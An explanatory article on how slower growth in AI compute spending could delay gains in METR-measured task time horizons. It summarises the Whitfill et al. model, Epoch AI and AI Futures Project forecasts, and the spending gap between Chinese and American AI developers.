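METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon. This is the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. Whitfill and colleagues asked what would happen to that trend if compute grew more slowly. Their argument has three steps:

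1. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute.
3. Time horizons and research compute have both grown at steady rates, so the growth rate of time horizons must be proportional to the growth rate of compute.

If Y is the time horizon and R is all the compute used for research and training, then:

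d log Y / dt = c × d log R / dt

The constant c measures how strongly time horizons respond to compute. At OpenAI, the two grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025, so c was close to 1. Halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of time horizons.

The table applies this to the three spending rates, assuming chips improve 45% a year and c equals 1. A tenfold increase in the time horizon would move a model from tasks that take two working days to tasks that take about a working month.

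| Growth in spending per year | Time horizon doubles every | Tenfold increase takes |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 4.7 months | 16 months |
| 2x | 7.8 months | 26 months |
| 1.3x | 13 months | 44 months |

Slowing from 4x to 2x would delay a tenfold increase by ten months and a hundredfold increase by about 20 months. Harder tasks would be delayed longer because more of the progress towards them would have to happen after the slowdown.

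Whitfill and colleagues based their own forecast on OpenAI's September 2025 spending projections, which ran to 2030, and assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. In this forecast, OpenAI's compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The table shows their results next to a separate forecast that Epoch AI published in 2025.

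| Milestone | If past growth continued | With slower compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes one-month tasks half the time | 2029 | 2033 |
| AI completes one-month tasks 80% of the time | Date from the old trend | 7 years later |
| An AI company owns or rents $1 trillion of compute | About 2030 | About 2035 |

Epoch's forecast covers compute, not capability. Epoch assumed that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, while building a new chip factory takes four to five years. Investors usually want to see returns on one project before they pay for a much larger one, so longer building times also slow funding. This slowdown has not appeared at OpenAI yet. Epoch assumed that OpenAI's compute stock would grow 2.2x a year without delays, but OpenAI planned to triple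 its compute spending in 2026.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of their model on two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. Time horizons rose steadily with compute in both families, and a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation (95% after they adjusted for inefficient training). Ten times as much compute gave a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. However, they estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and the gains levelled off slightly for the largest models.

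That levelling off could make delays much longer. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for diminishing returns, the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model made little difference. If staff kept growing 1.6x a year, halving the growth rate of compute would cut the growth rate of time horizons by 45% instead of 50%.

The most disputed assumption is that experiments, not researchers, limit how fast algorithms improve. If AI systems could do much of the research and needed little compute to test their ideas, they could keep improving even if spending slowed. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so AI is already adding a lot of research labour. But those agents also run on chips, and experiments with large models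 still need many more chips.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) criticises METR's measurements, reanalysing its data on 228 software tasks and proposing other ways to estimate the time horizon. A different method could change the estimated growth rate and every date that depends on it. Software tasks are also only part of what people want from AI, so a delay in the time horizon would not necessarily delay every use.

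Other forecasters have brought their dates forward during 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that its developer would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The forecasters later began using the leading AI company's revenue as another guide to when automated coders will arrive, so a sales slowdown could push their dates back.

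AI Futures Project also expects the growth of compute and staff to slow in later years, which it told a reader stretches out the later part of its forecast. A funding slowdown that began in 2028 would therefore barely affect its median date of mid-2028 for an automated coder, but would matter much more if the automated coder proved harder to build. The Whitfill forecast has the same pattern, since OpenAI's projected slowdown also begins around 2028.

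### What Chinese developers do with less money

Chinese AI companies offer some evidence of how well a developer can do with much less money. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The asset manager Evli reports that the revenues of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are on the order of a billion dollars. Moonshot's $3.5 billion round this summer was one of the largest for an AI developer outside the US, but Anthropic raised more than 30 times as much in November.

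The gap in capability is much smaller than the gap in spending. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the strongest model in cybersecurity among those with published weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It performs about as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. Frontier training compute grows 5x a year, so today's frontier models would use about 2.4 times as much compute as models from that time. In 2025, Z.ai was spending at roughly one sixteenth of Anthropic's rate. Cybersecurity is only one skill, and Z.ai's spending has probably changed since, but the comparison suggests that a follower can get more capability per dollar than a leader.

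Developers also use Chinese models heavily. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-July, six of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models, were Chinese, including the top five. OpenRouter's customers can easily switch to a cheaper model, so they are not typical of all AI users. Low prices also explain why Chinese companies have so many users and so little revenue.

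The comparison with Chinese companies does not show that American companies could cut their spending by 90% and fall only half a year behind. American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, so their low spending does not necessarily mean that they lack money. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the US and 10% to China, including chips made in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Huawei's large data centre in Horinger has 7% of the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre.

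The controls also reduce how much computing power Chinese companies get per dollar. In 2025, the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, offered about a third of the H100's peak performance per dollar and a seventh of the GB300's. Epoch AI found in a study of more than 1,600 job postings that Chinese developers still rely on Nvidia chips but are exploring domestic ones. According to Fortune, the food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese processors.

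Smuggling makes China's chip supply harder to measure. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though trade records alone can't prove it.

Chinese companies also benefit from the leaders' spending. They can study published research, avoid experiments that have failed elsewhere, and train on the answers of stronger models. If this saved them much research, they should use a larger share of their research compute for final training runs than the leaders do. Epoch AI found that pattern at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, and called the evidence inconclusive because it had only three companies to compare.

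Slower funding for OpenAI and Anthropic could help Chinese companies catch up even as overall AI progress slowed. Once they had caught up, they would have fewer stronger models to learn from and would have to pay for more of their own experiments.
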